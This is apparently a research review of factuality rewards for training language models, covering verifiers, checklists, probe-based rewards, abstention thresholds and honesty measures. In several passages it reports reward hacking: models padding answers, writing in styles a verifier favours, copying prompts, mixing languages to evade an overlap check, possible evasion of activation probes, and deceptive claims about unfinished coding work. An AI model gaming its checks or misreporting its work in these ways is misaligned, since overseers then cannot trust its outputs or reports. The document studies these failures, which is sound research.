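The binary reward reduced errors only slightly more than the VeriScore reward did, but it preserved helpfulness much better. The VeriScore reward in this test had no relevance term, however, and training with it ran for half as many steps. Its low AlpacaEval score is consistent with the low win rate that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found when they rewarded precision alone, a problem they largely fixed by adding relevance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the binary reward is better than their full reward.

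Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no reward is harder to exploit because it gives no partial credit. When they rewarded the share of claims in which a verifier found no contradiction, the model added correct but less relevant statements. The model also exploited a reward based on the same verifier's rating from 0 to 10, by writing in styles that the verifier rated higher.

A model can also exploit the binary reward. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model, its answers became too short to be informative. This is unsurprising because the original model's biographies averaged 30.0 claims, only 8.8 of them correct, so hardly any full-length biography could be free of errors. In the main experiment, training cut the average to 13.6 claims, 8.6 of them correct. This removed about 16 of 21 errors per biography with almost no loss of correct information, which is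 better for most readers.

On short questions from PopQA, a trivia test, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, mainly because the model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions. When it had to guess, its accuracy barely changed (from 20.2% to 20.6%), so the training seems to have changed when the model answers without changing its knowledge.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested lenient verifiers in a setting where a program can determine the true reward exactly. Training against a lenient verifier lowered the true reward in every replication, though not always significantly. Chen, Asai and colleagues' results show no sign of a large effect. The error rate fell by 24 points in their test, which required evidence for each claim and so would have counted invented claims as errors even if they were too obscure for any page to contradict.

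### A checklist of what the model already knows

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, do all the searching before training starts. Their method, developed at the Chinese technology company Baidu, is called KLCF. Its preparation has four steps:

1. A base model, which has had no training as an assistant, answers about 13,000 questions.
2. An extractor lists the claims in its answers.
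3. Qwen2.5-72B checks each claim against a saved copy of Wikipedia.
4. The supported claims for each question, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, become a checklist of about 11 facts. Supported and refuted claims are also used to train a truthfulness model, which estimates the probability that a claim is true without looking anything up.

During reinforcement learning, a small model marks each fact on the checklist as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The main part of the reward is

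R = ¼ × recall + ¼ × precision + ½ × truthfulness.

Recall is the share of the checklist that the answer covers correctly. Precision is the share of the checklist facts mentioned in the answer that it gets right. Truthfulness is the average probability that the truthfulness model gives to the answer's claims. If an answer about Wegener gets six of ten checklist facts right, contradicts one and omits three, and its claims average 0.8 for truthfulness, the reward is ¼ × 0.60 + ¼ × 0.86 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.76. Smaller terms penalise very long answers and reward general quality.

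Padding earns less reward under the checklist than under a plain count of supported claims, because 29 statements about weather forecasting would cover none of Wegener's life. But the checklist can include only facts that the base model stated. If the base model never mentioned that geologists later accepted continental drift, an answer that leaves this out loses no reward.

The table shows the effect of each part on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. LongWiki is a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, and recall up to 32 counts supported claims. For the win rate, GPT-4.1 compared answers to LongFact questions with the base model's answers.

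| Reward | FActScore on biographies | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall up to 32 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| Both | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone made the model accurate but cautious, while using both parts of the reward improved accuracy without reducing detail. The win rates are high partly because a base model is easy to beat. They are also a poor measure of accuracy, since the model trained only on the checklist won 95% of comparisons on LongFact even though its precision there was slightly lower than the base model's.

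A simpler reward, which combines FActScore and the number of claims, performs nearly as well as KLCF. Li and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to answer questions, and used it to compare the two rewards. KLCF reached an F1 of 0.651 on LongWiki and 0.692 on LongFact, compared with 0.610 and 0.685 for the simpler reward. On *FACTORY*, the simpler reward scored slightly higher, at 0.247 against 0.242.

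KLCF's clearest advantage is its speed. Computing the rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore. At that rate, the time saved exceeds the 20 hours of preparation after about 78 steps, and two passes through the questions take roughly 400 steps. Li and colleagues describe the reward as free of external knowledge, but this is true only during reinforcement learning, because the checklist and the truthfulness model both depend on Wikipedia. They acknowledge that the method can reinforce the base model's mistakes and can't teach it new facts.

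### Rewards read from activations

The truthfulness model reads claims as text. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the reward from a model's activations, using probes like those that detect errors. The study, from the interpretability company Goodfire, used Google's Gemma 3 12B. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web to label the probes' training data.

The reward doesn't apply to the answer itself. When a probe flags part of an answer as probably false, such as the date 1920, the model gets a separate prompt asking it to keep, retract or correct the statement. For a correction or retraction, the reward is

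R = P(resolved) × legibility × relevance.

A second set of probes estimates P(resolved), the probability that the response dealt with the error. The original model scores the other two. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, though the probes first needed Gemini's labels.

They report 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model produced. This reduction has three parts:

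- 10 percentage points come from the trained model making fewer errors in its first draft.
- 35 come from inserting corrections into the answer while the model is still writing it, which makes the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 come from the corrections themselves.

Only the first part of the reduction remains when the trained model is used without the probes. The full reduction also requires generating 32 possible corrections for each flagged statement and choosing the best. The original model made about 30% fewer errors without any reinforcement learning when it used the same probes and had corrections inserted as it wrote. The 58% reduction is therefore a result for the whole system and isn't comparable with the reductions in the other studies.

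The trained model's answers averaged 63.4 checkable items, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't achieve its 10% by giving less information. In a blind comparison, Gemini rated the trained model's answers better in 50.9% of cases.

Training against a probe could teach a model to change its activations so that the probe no longer detects errors. Prasad and colleagues guard against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training can affect the reward only through the words it writes. The probes worked equally well for choosing corrections when they were later run on the trained model's own activations, which suggests that the model hadn't learned to evade them. But training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that evasion might appear with longer training.

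### When the training checker also grades the test

A model can raise its factuality reward by making fewer errors or by making errors that the checker misses. If a similar checker scores the final test, both also raise the test score. The four studies differ in how similar their training and test checkers are.

| Study | Checker or labels in training | Checker in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B with Google results | VeriScore's own small models with Google results |
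| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Qwen3-32B with saved web pages, looking for contradictions | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini with retrieved passages, looking for support |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B with a copy of Wikipedia | Qwen2.5-72B, mostly with a copy of Wikipedia |
| Prasad and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same instructions and tools |

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues changed the checker for their test, which rules out a model that exploits only the peculiarities of Llama 3.3 70B. But both checkers follow VeriScore's procedure and rely on Google, so they are likely to share mistakes, such as accepting a false claim that several websites repeat. Prasad and colleagues checked samples of Gemini's labels by hand, which gives some protection against errors.

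*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a formula to separate gains in acceptance from gains in correctness. If a verifier accepts a share p of a model's outputs, and a share q of the accepted ones are wrong, the share that is accepted and correct is p(1 − q). Suppose training raises p from 60% to 90% while q rises from 10% to 45%. The reward goes up by half, but the share of correct outputs falls from 54% to 49.5%. In the paper's experiments, when half of the accepted outputs were wrong at the start, acceptance rose and correctness fell throughout training. When a tenth were wrong, both rose. The verifier's record of accepted and rejected outputs was compatible with different trends in correctness, so a developer can't tell from the reward alone whether correctness is rising or falling.

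A better verifier reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied training that rewards answers for meeting written criteria, and compared each training verifier's verdicts with those of a panel of judges. The gap was clearest for a verifier that agreed with the panel on 76% to 82% of answers. But even with a verifier that agreed on 92%, the panel kept rejecting some of the improvements the verifier newly credited.

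The gain of 23.1 points is probably too large to be entirely an artefact. Suppose that, before training, VeriScore accepted 85% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A measured precision of 45.0% would then mean that about 47% of the claims were true. If training hadn't changed that share, measured precision could reach 68.1% only if VeriScore now accepted about 53% of false claims, or about 40% if it also accepted every true claim. Smaller changes in VeriScore's accuracy are more plausible and would account for part of the gain. For example, if the trained model's claims were easier to look up, and VeriScore now accepted 95% of the true ones and still 10% of the false ones, the true share would be 68%, compared with 77% if VeriScore's accuracy hadn't changed.

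Chen, Asai and colleagues provided more direct evidence by training Qwen3-8B with VeriScore as the reward and testing it with a different procedure and different models. The share of unsupported claims still fell by 21 points. Tian and colleagues' human counts had also confirmed most of the gain that FActScore measured. A large gain measured by the checker used in training is therefore probably mostly real but somewhat inflated. Small differences between rewards, such as the three points between the binary reward and VeriScore, could easily come from the checkers.

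Human checking would settle the larger question with only 80 hours of work, if experts labelled 200 claims from different answers by the original model and 200 by the trained one, at 12 minutes per claim. The margin of error on the difference would be about ten percentage points, which is small enough to confirm a gain of 23 points but too large to choose between two rewards that differ by three.

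## What a penalty on errors teaches a model to leave out

A model can avoid a false claim by stating the correct fact, which it may not know, or by leaving the claim out, which is always possible. How much it leaves out depends on how the reward scores doubtful claims, and simple algebra shows when stating such a claim lowers the expected reward.

### When a claim is worth stating

Suppose a model has written most of an answer about Alfred Wegener and could add the name of the ship that first took him to Greenland. The name it would give has a probability p of being right. If the reward is +1 for a true claim, −λ for a false one and 0 for leaving the claim out, stating the name changes the expected reward by p − λ(1 − p). This is positive only if

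p > λ/(1 + λ).

With no penalty on errors, any guess is worth making. When the penalty λ is 1, a claim is worth including only if it is more than 50% likely to be correct. This threshold rises to 75% for λ = 3 and 90% for λ = 9.

Factual precision works differently because it is an average. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewarded a smoothed version, in which an answer with F supported claims out of T scores F/(T + 1). Adding a claim with probability p of being supported changes the expected score to (F + p)/(T + 2), which is higher only if p exceeds the current score. If 8 of 9 claims are supported, the score is 0.80. Adding a claim with a 70% chance of being supported lowers the expected score to 8.7/11, or 0.79, while adding one with a 90% chance raises it to 0.81. The threshold therefore rises with the accuracy of the answer, so the reward favors omitting a 70% claim on a subject where the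 model is usually accurate and including an equally doubtful one where it is often wrong. Without the 1 in the denominator, the best answer would be the single claim most likely to be supported, because adding a less likely claim would lower the expected average.

The bonus for detail in the same reward lowers the threshold, in this example from 80% to 79% with the smaller weight that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried and to 72% with the larger one. This fits their finding that the larger weight produced more claims.

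An all-or-nothing reward gives 1 to an answer without errors and 0 to any other. If an answer has a 60% chance of being free of errors, adding a claim that is 70% likely to be correct lowers that chance to 42%. Even a claim that is 99% likely to be correct lowers it slightly, so an answer with no claims is the most likely to earn the reward.

| Reward | A claim pays if its probability is above | Effect of adding a 70% claim |
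|---|---|---|
| +1 if true, −1 if false | 50% | +0.4 |
| +1 if true, −3 if false | 75% | −0.2 |
| +1 if true, −9 if false | 90% | −2.0 |
| Smoothed precision, 8 of 9 claims true so far | 80% | From 0.80 to 0.79 |
| All-or-nothing, rest has a 60% chance of being right | 100% | From 0.60 to 0.42 |

Training can push a model toward shorter answers even if the model never calculates its odds of making an error. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, an answer with 30 claims has a 4% chance of being free of errors, and one with five claims has a 59% chance. Under an all-or-nothing reward, most of the rewarded answers in each group will therefore be short, and training will make short answers more likely whether or not the model can tell which claims are doubtful.

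Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the effect of such a threshold on multiple-choice questions. They trained Llama 2 7B by reinforcement learning with a reward of +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, and added a fifth option for declining to answer. In one version, declining also earned −3, so guessing could never score lower than declining. In the other, declining earned 0, so answering had the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right was above 60%. As the questions became less familiar, the first model increasingly guessed at random and the second increasingly declined. The same happened with trivia questions without answer options.

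### Stating the penalty openly

Most tests of language models don't penalise wrong answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why models still guess when they are unsure, despite so much work on the problem. They show that errors begin in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Even if that text contained no errors, a model that can't reliably tell valid statements from invalid ones would generate some, at a rate at least roughly twice its misclassification rate. This is clearest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

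Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead. But nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for that answer, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. They propose telling the model in each question to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The formula t/(1 − t) comes from solving the first threshold above for the penalty. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9, and for t = 0.75 it is 3 (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip).

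Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some national exams do it. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should include the penalty and that established benchmarks should adopt it, since a separate hallucination test has little effect if the main leaderboards still reward guessing. If the penalty is hidden, whether a model that answers often beats one that answers rarely depends on the value chosen. Including it in the question lets the same model do well under different penalties by changing how often it answers. A tester can then check that the model makes fewer mistakes at a confidence threshold of t = 0.9 than at t = 0.5.

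The argument needs adapting for long answers. Kalai and colleagues would count a biography with one or more falsehoods as a single error, though they accept that degrees of error would be more natural. At t = 0.9, a 30-claim biography would then be worth writing only if each claim were almost certain to be true. A stated penalty would have to apply to each claim to avoid the problems of an all-or-nothing reward. *Nature* published a version of the paper in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Its core experiments tested four leading models on 4,326 short factual questions, with different instructions about abstaining, so they don't cover paragraph-length answers either. *Reproducing the experiments* provides the code.

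A second objection is that people seldom state a penalty when they ask a question. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to answer "I don't know" if a question had no answer. When they removed the instruction from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. Their instruction didn't mention points, and other training might generalise better, but the result suggests that a model can learn caution as a response to particular wording. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before each conversation. That would restore the caution, but the model would then apply the same threshold to every question, whether it was about a drug dose or for a pub quiz.

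OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. In a long answer, abstaining usually means leaving something out, and the loss depends on how much of the omitted material was true.

### How much true information disappears

In the same 2025 study, Wang, Yang and colleagues gave short answers a reward of 1 if they were right, 0.1 if the model refused and 0 if they were wrong, so guessing earned more on average than refusing if the guess had more than a 10% chance of being right. Long answers earned a reward of 1 only if a language model found support for every claim. The researchers subtracted up to 0.2 from answers with little information, and another 0.2 from those with formatting errors such as meaningless repetition.

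The table shows the effect on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The claim counts are derived from the study's averages. In FACTS Grounding, models answer from a supplied document, so "true" means supported by that document.

| Test | True claims per answer, before and after | False claims per answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
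| FACTS Grounding | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

On biographies, where most of the original claims were false, training removed about ten false claims per answer and added a true one. On the other two tests, where the model was already fairly accurate, training removed about three true claims for every false one. We would expect this loss of true claims from an all-or-nothing reward, which discourages claims that are 95% likely to be true as well as those that are 30% likely.

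The trained model also refused to write roughly 30% of the biographies. The study counts a refusal without any claims as fully correct, so refusals could account for most of the rise in fully correct biographies from 5% to 44%. If they do, only about one in five of the biographies the model wrote had no errors.

Refusing was also quicker to learn than answering correctly. When the researchers trained another model, its rate of wrong answers to trivia questions fell steeply in the first 40 steps, but its share of right answers did not rise noticeably until later.

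Two other rewards were meant to keep the answers informative. The first was higher when a judge found the new answer more informative than the untrained model's. It barely increased the number of claims, perhaps because the judge penalized the errors in longer answers. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the untrained model's answer. It made answers longer, but accuracy was the lowest of all the versions on all three tests. Neither reward specified what information was missing.

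### Rewarding the information a question calls for

In August 2026, the same group published a study that does specify it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, wrote a rubric for every question, a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each drafted one, and a third model merged the drafts into a list of at most 25 points, some required and some optional. If an answer covers r_c of r_t required points and o_c of o_t optional ones, its coverage C is

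- 0.8 × r_c/r_t, if any required point is missing;
- 0.8 + 0.2 × o_c/o_t, if every required point is there (or just 0.8, if the rubric has no optional points).

Suppose the rubric for Wegener has five required points, including the later acceptance of continental drift, and two optional ones. An answer that leaves out the later acceptance but covers everything else scores 0.64. An answer with all five required points and one optional point scores 0.9.

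The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 4,000 prompts, half of which came with a document, and changed only the reward. The strictest reward is G, which is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise. The mixed reward is

R = 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1B,

where B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model. An unsupported sentence now costs half the reward instead of all of it. With five required points, covering one more adds 0.064. If the judge credits only correct points and the rest of the answer has a 60% chance of being fully supported, a new point is worth including when its probability exceeds 82%. If that chance is only 20%, the threshold falls to 61%. Under G alone, no uncertain point is ever worth including.

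The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. The first three columns of figures are averages over FACTS Grounding, LongFact and two sets of FActScore biographies, one written from memory and the other with the subject's Wikipedia article. The last two columns cover other skills. CL-bench uses checklists to test how well a model learns from material in the prompt, and the creative writing column gives the share of comparisons won against a fixed model.

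| Reward | Fully supported answers | Factual sentences | Coverage | Creative writing | CL-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.214 | 16.0 | 0.459 | 0.208 | 0.126 |
| Support only | 0.412 | 11.7 | 0.334 | 0.108 | 0.090 |
| Support, detail, preference | 0.308 | 19.9 | 0.418 | 0.206 | 0.131 |
| Support, rubric | 0.258 | 23.0 | 0.480 | 0.180 | 0.135 |
| Support, rubric, preference | 0.273 | 24.9 | 0.499 | 0.292 | 0.136 |
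| Rubric only | 0.097 | 36.0 | 0.546 | 0.376 | 0.159 |

Rewarding only support nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but it reduced coverage by about a quarter and halved the win rate in creative writing, where few sentences need factual support. The DeepSeek model lost more, with its coverage falling from 0.364 to 0.163, its CL-bench score from 0.064 to 0.017 and its creative writing score from 0.046 to 0.016. In early runs its answers shrank so quickly that the researchers added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. Only the mixed reward improved all the measures of support, coverage and other skills for both models, although its gain in fully supported answers was much smaller on Qwen3-4B (from 0.214 to 0.273).

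The loss of coverage on Qwen3-4B is less certain than the average suggests. About 70% of it comes from biographies written from memory, where coverage fell from 0.39 to below 0.05 with every reward, including the one for coverage alone, so the reward for support can't be the specific cause. The researchers tested the untrained model differently, which might explain the drop. For biographies written with the article, coverage rose according to one judging model and fell according to the other. The clearest loss is on FACTS Grounding, where coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.43. The DeepSeek results are stronger evidence because coverage was lower on all four tests with both judging models.

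The share of fully supported answers also depends on length. The next table covers only FACTS Grounding with Qwen3-4B. The last column is a rough estimate of the share of individual sentences that are supported, assuming errors are independent.

| Reward | Factual sentences | Fully supported answers | Estimated support per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.5 | 44% | 92% |
| Support only | 4.6 | 81% | 96% |
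| Support, rubric, preference | 15.4 | 58% | 97% |
| Rubric only | 28.4 | 25% | 95% |

By this estimate, the mixed reward produced more than three times as many sentences as the strict one, and they were at least as reliable. Even the reward for coverage alone seems to have made individual sentences more reliable, although far fewer whole answers were free of errors. *From Refuse to Richness* also reports that the support for individual claims changed much less during training than the other two measures did. On this test, therefore, nearly half of the strict reward's gain in fully supported answers probably came from the model writing less.

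RioRAG, a method from Renmin University and Baidu, rewards coverage without any separate penalty for errors. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained models that read web pages before they answer. For each question, a language model extracts short facts from every retrieved page and merges them into a checklist. The reward is the share of the checklist that the answer covers. Beyond a length l₀, the training program multiplies this share by

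exp(−k((l − l₀)/τ)^m),

where l is the length of the answer and k, τ and m set how steeply the reward falls.

On LongFact, the trained model covered 72.8% of the reference facts, compared with 62.8% for a model trained by DPO and 49.6% for a baseline that was only given the same kind of web pages. On a second benchmark, its hallucination score was also lower than the baseline's, at 20.9 compared with 37.0. This is probably because every checklist item came from a retrieved page, so using the pages raised the model's reward more than adding facts from memory. A model without search can't use retrieved pages, and a checklist could push it to guess.

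The limit on length was necessary because, without it, the answers grew much longer while the reward barely changed, and coverage on LongFact was only 56.2%. Any error in the pages also ends up in the checklist, and the model is rewarded for repeating it.

### When the checker is wrong

The thresholds so far assume that the checker recognises every true and false claim. In practice, a model is rewarded for claims that the checker accepts. If it accepts a share s of true claims and e of false ones, and t is the original threshold λ/(1 + λ), stating a claim pays when

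p > (t − e)/(s − e).

The first two rows below use the same acceptance rates as the earlier example of a famous and an obscure subject. The third row is for invented details that the checker rarely catches.

| Claims | s | e | Threshold with λ = 1 | Threshold with λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to look up | 0.95 | 0.10 | 47% | 76% |
| Hard to look up | 0.50 | 0.10 | Never pays | Never pays |
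| Falsehoods rarely caught | 0.95 | 0.60 | Always pays | 43% |

The middle row applies even to obscure facts that the model would always get right. A larger penalty discourages falsehoods that the checker rarely catches, but it also causes the model to leave out more facts that are true but obscure.

Reward models, which score answers without looking anything up, are prone to both accepting false answers and rejecting correct ones on unfamiliar subjects. Kang and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model to classify answers as correct or false. For both kinds, half of the familiar training examples were correct, but the unfamiliar examples were all correct for the first kind and all false for the second. As the test questions became less familiar, the first kind came closer to accepting every answer and the second to rejecting every answer. A reward model's score for an obscure biography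 may therefore depend less on the biography than on the labels of the obscure examples in its training data.

Kang and colleagues found that overly high scores do more harm than overly low ones. A possible reason, based on the algebra, is that an answer that scores too high teaches the model to repeat a falsehood, whereas one that scores too low mostly teaches it to say less. They therefore built "conservative" reward models, which avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers. On biographies and plots of books and films, models trained with these wrote accurate answers more reliably than models trained with ordinary reward models or supervised fine-tuning. But a conservative reward model is also more likely to reject true claims about obscure subjects, so training with one may reduce coverage.

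A checker can also be right about every sentence and still reward a useless answer. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, trained to answer insurance questions. When the training penalised content that the source text didn't support, the model began to copy its prompt word for word. A copied sentence is always supported, so the model benefits from including it under any of the rewards above.

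A penalty for overlapping phrases led the model to mix Chinese and English, which got around the overlap check. After a single language was required, its answers became repetitive, which needed a fourth penalty. Training against a detector can teach a model to evade it as well as to be honest, though here anyone who read the answers could see each evasion.

The final version had a hallucination rate of 0.6%, compared with 2.8% for Qwen3-32B, and its average on general benchmarks fell by only about half a point. However, the hallucination rate was measured with HHEM, the detector that supplied the reward, so part of the improvement may be specific to that detector. In a blind comparison on real insurance queries, a larger model from the same project had a factuality rate of 92.5%, compared with 89.6% for a general model given the same business training. That comparison covers the whole training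 programme, so it can't isolate the effect of the penalties.

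## Whether trained models become more truthful

Training against a checker usually lowers the number of false claims in a model's answers, but a false claim can disappear for several reasons. Suppose that, before training, a model writes that the ship *Fram* first took Alfred Wegener to Greenland. The ship was in fact the *Danmark*. After training the false claim is gone, and any of these changes could explain it:

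| What changed | What the model now writes | How a tester could tell |
|---|---|---|
| More knowledge | The ship was the *Danmark* | It gives the right name even when it has to answer, and it couldn't before |
| Better selection | Nothing about the ship | It still gives the wrong name when it has to answer |
| Better expression of doubt | The ship may have been the *Fram* | Claims with this wording are wrong about as often as the wording suggests |
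| More honesty | The *Danmark*, although the user suggested the *Fram* | It already gave the right name when nobody was pressing it |

An error rate can improve in all four cases, because it depends only on which claims the answer makes and whether evidence backs them.

### Knowing more and choosing better

Fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts to a model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted short factual questions by how reliably a model could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on sets with different shares of unfamiliar facts. The model learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones, and the more of them it learned, the more mistakes it made about things it had known before. Stopping training early prevented much of this loss of accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models acquire facts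 mainly in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches them to use those facts better. They tested only short answers, but the FLAME study found something similar in biographies, where training on the most accurate texts produced the least accurate model.

Reinforcement learning with a factuality reward has a different limitation, which is that the reward marks a claim as good or bad without supplying the right name or date. A model can therefore learn a new fact only by happening to guess it. That fits the trivia results of Chen, Asai and colleagues, whose training cut wrong answers by more than half but left accuracy at about 20% when the model had to guess.

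Two small OpenAI models show how far better selection can go by itself. SimpleQA is a test made up of short, difficult factual questions. Kalai and colleagues compare the results of o4-mini and its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |

The newer model answered slightly fewer questions correctly, so there is no evidence that its knowledge improved. If it had declined questions at random, its share of correct answers would have fallen to about 12%. The share fell by only two points, so nearly all the refusals replaced wrong answers. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 24% to 46%.

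Selection can also add true claims. It probably did so for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' model, which gave more supported facts on hard prompts after training.

### Expressing doubt

A model can include a doubtful claim and state its confidence in it, instead of omitting the claim. Its confidence estimates are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims it calls 70% likely are true. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs that contain such estimates. In the first stage, the model imitated summaries of several sampled answers, with more confidence attached to claims that appeared in more samples. In the second, a simulated reader used the model's paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward rose with the probability the reader gave to the right answer.

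A logarithmic reward shows why this favours accurate estimates. Suppose that the model has a 70% chance of being right about the ship, and that the reader adopts whatever probability the model states. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to what turns out to be true, the expected reward is

- −0.61 if the model states 70%;
- −0.69 if it states 50%;
- −0.93 if it states 95%.

Training penalizes both overconfidence and excessive caution, so it does not teach the model to drop a claim just because it is doubtful. Band and colleagues found that simulated and human readers made better-calibrated predictions from this model's paragraphs than from those of models trained for factual accuracy alone, and that the predictions were similarly accurate.

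*LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead edits individual claims. A program checks the claims in an answer and rewrites the false ones as statements of uncertainty. The model then trains on the revised answers, first by imitation and then with preference pairs. This reduced errors and kept the answers detailed. But if the checker rejected obscure true claims, the model would learn to express uncertainty about those too.

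Checkers also differ in how they treat hedged claims. An extractor may skip "the ship may have been the *Fram*", so a model can improve its score by adding "may" to every claim. A calibration test would detect this, unlike a count of false claims.

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked current models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and others about real but little-known ones. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented, and tended to make up details about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items appear in the training data just enough to encourage a guess. Reasoning before answering made GPT-5.2 decline considerably more often, especially on obscure items, but made DeepSeek's model decline less often. Reasoning seems to make a model more cautious only if something else in its training has rewarded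 caution.

### Honesty

A lower error rate doesn't establish that a model has become more honest. If a model consistently gives 1915 as the date of Wegener's book but the checker accepts only 1920, a factuality reward teaches the model to be dishonest. When the checker is right, the same training can make an honest answer more rewarding than a convenient one.

The MASK benchmark measures honesty separately, by comparing a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. Ren and colleagues found that directly altering a model's internal representations could make it more honest. A developer could run MASK before and after factuality training. If errors fell but honesty stayed the same, the improvement would have to come from one of the other three changes.

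OpenAI trained GPT-5 for a related kind of honesty, about its own work. According to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that it couldn't complete, such as programming without the necessary network access or answering with a broken search tool, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The table compares gpt-5-thinking with the earlier reasoning model o3.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
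|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers in coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive answers with broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive answers about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised (AbstentionBench) | 44% | 53% |

A model that claims to have run a test it never ran contradicts the record of its own actions, which is closer to lying than repeating a wrong date from a web page. The claim could still be a fabrication with no belief behind it. The improvements were by far the largest on the first three tests, which closely resemble the situations in OpenAI's training. On AbstentionBench, a public test that includes underspecified questions and false premises, the gain was only nine points. This suggests that the model learned to admit failure in familiar situations more than it learned to be honest in general.

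OpenAI reports further progress on similar tests for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, misrepresented its coding work about four times as often and failed to mention a missing search tool about ten times as often, with both models at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI selected the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, so the results don't show how often either model misleads people in ordinary use.

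### Training that ignores facts

Much of a reasoning model's training rewards only the final answer to mathematics or programming problems. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that reasoning models made more unsupported claims in long answers than similar direct models. Li and Ng (2025) report the same for short questions in *The Hallucination Dilemma*. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, 45.2% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were truthful, compared with 53.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no large-scale training of this kind.

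Some of the other comparisons are harder to interpret. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, a model must pick the correct one of two answers, so guessing should score about 50%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1's reasoning scored 11.6%. It may have failed to give its choice in a form that the test could read, since lack of knowledge can't explain a score that far below chance.

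Li and Ng offer three explanations for why rewarding only the final answer might increase errors. First, training updates are noisy when right answers are rare. If a right answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0, wrong answers have no effect on the basic form of training. When the model has a probability p of being right, the typical fluctuation in an update is √((1 − p)/p) times its average size, so the two are equal when p is 50%, and the fluctuation is about ten times the average when p is 1%. Second, the model has to keep trying varied answers to find a right one, so it produces statements that are probably false. Third, a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward and so gets no signal to change.

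These are good reasons to expect slow and unstable learning, but none shows that a model will become less accurate about facts. A simpler explanation is that the reward doesn't penalize guessing, since a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn 0.

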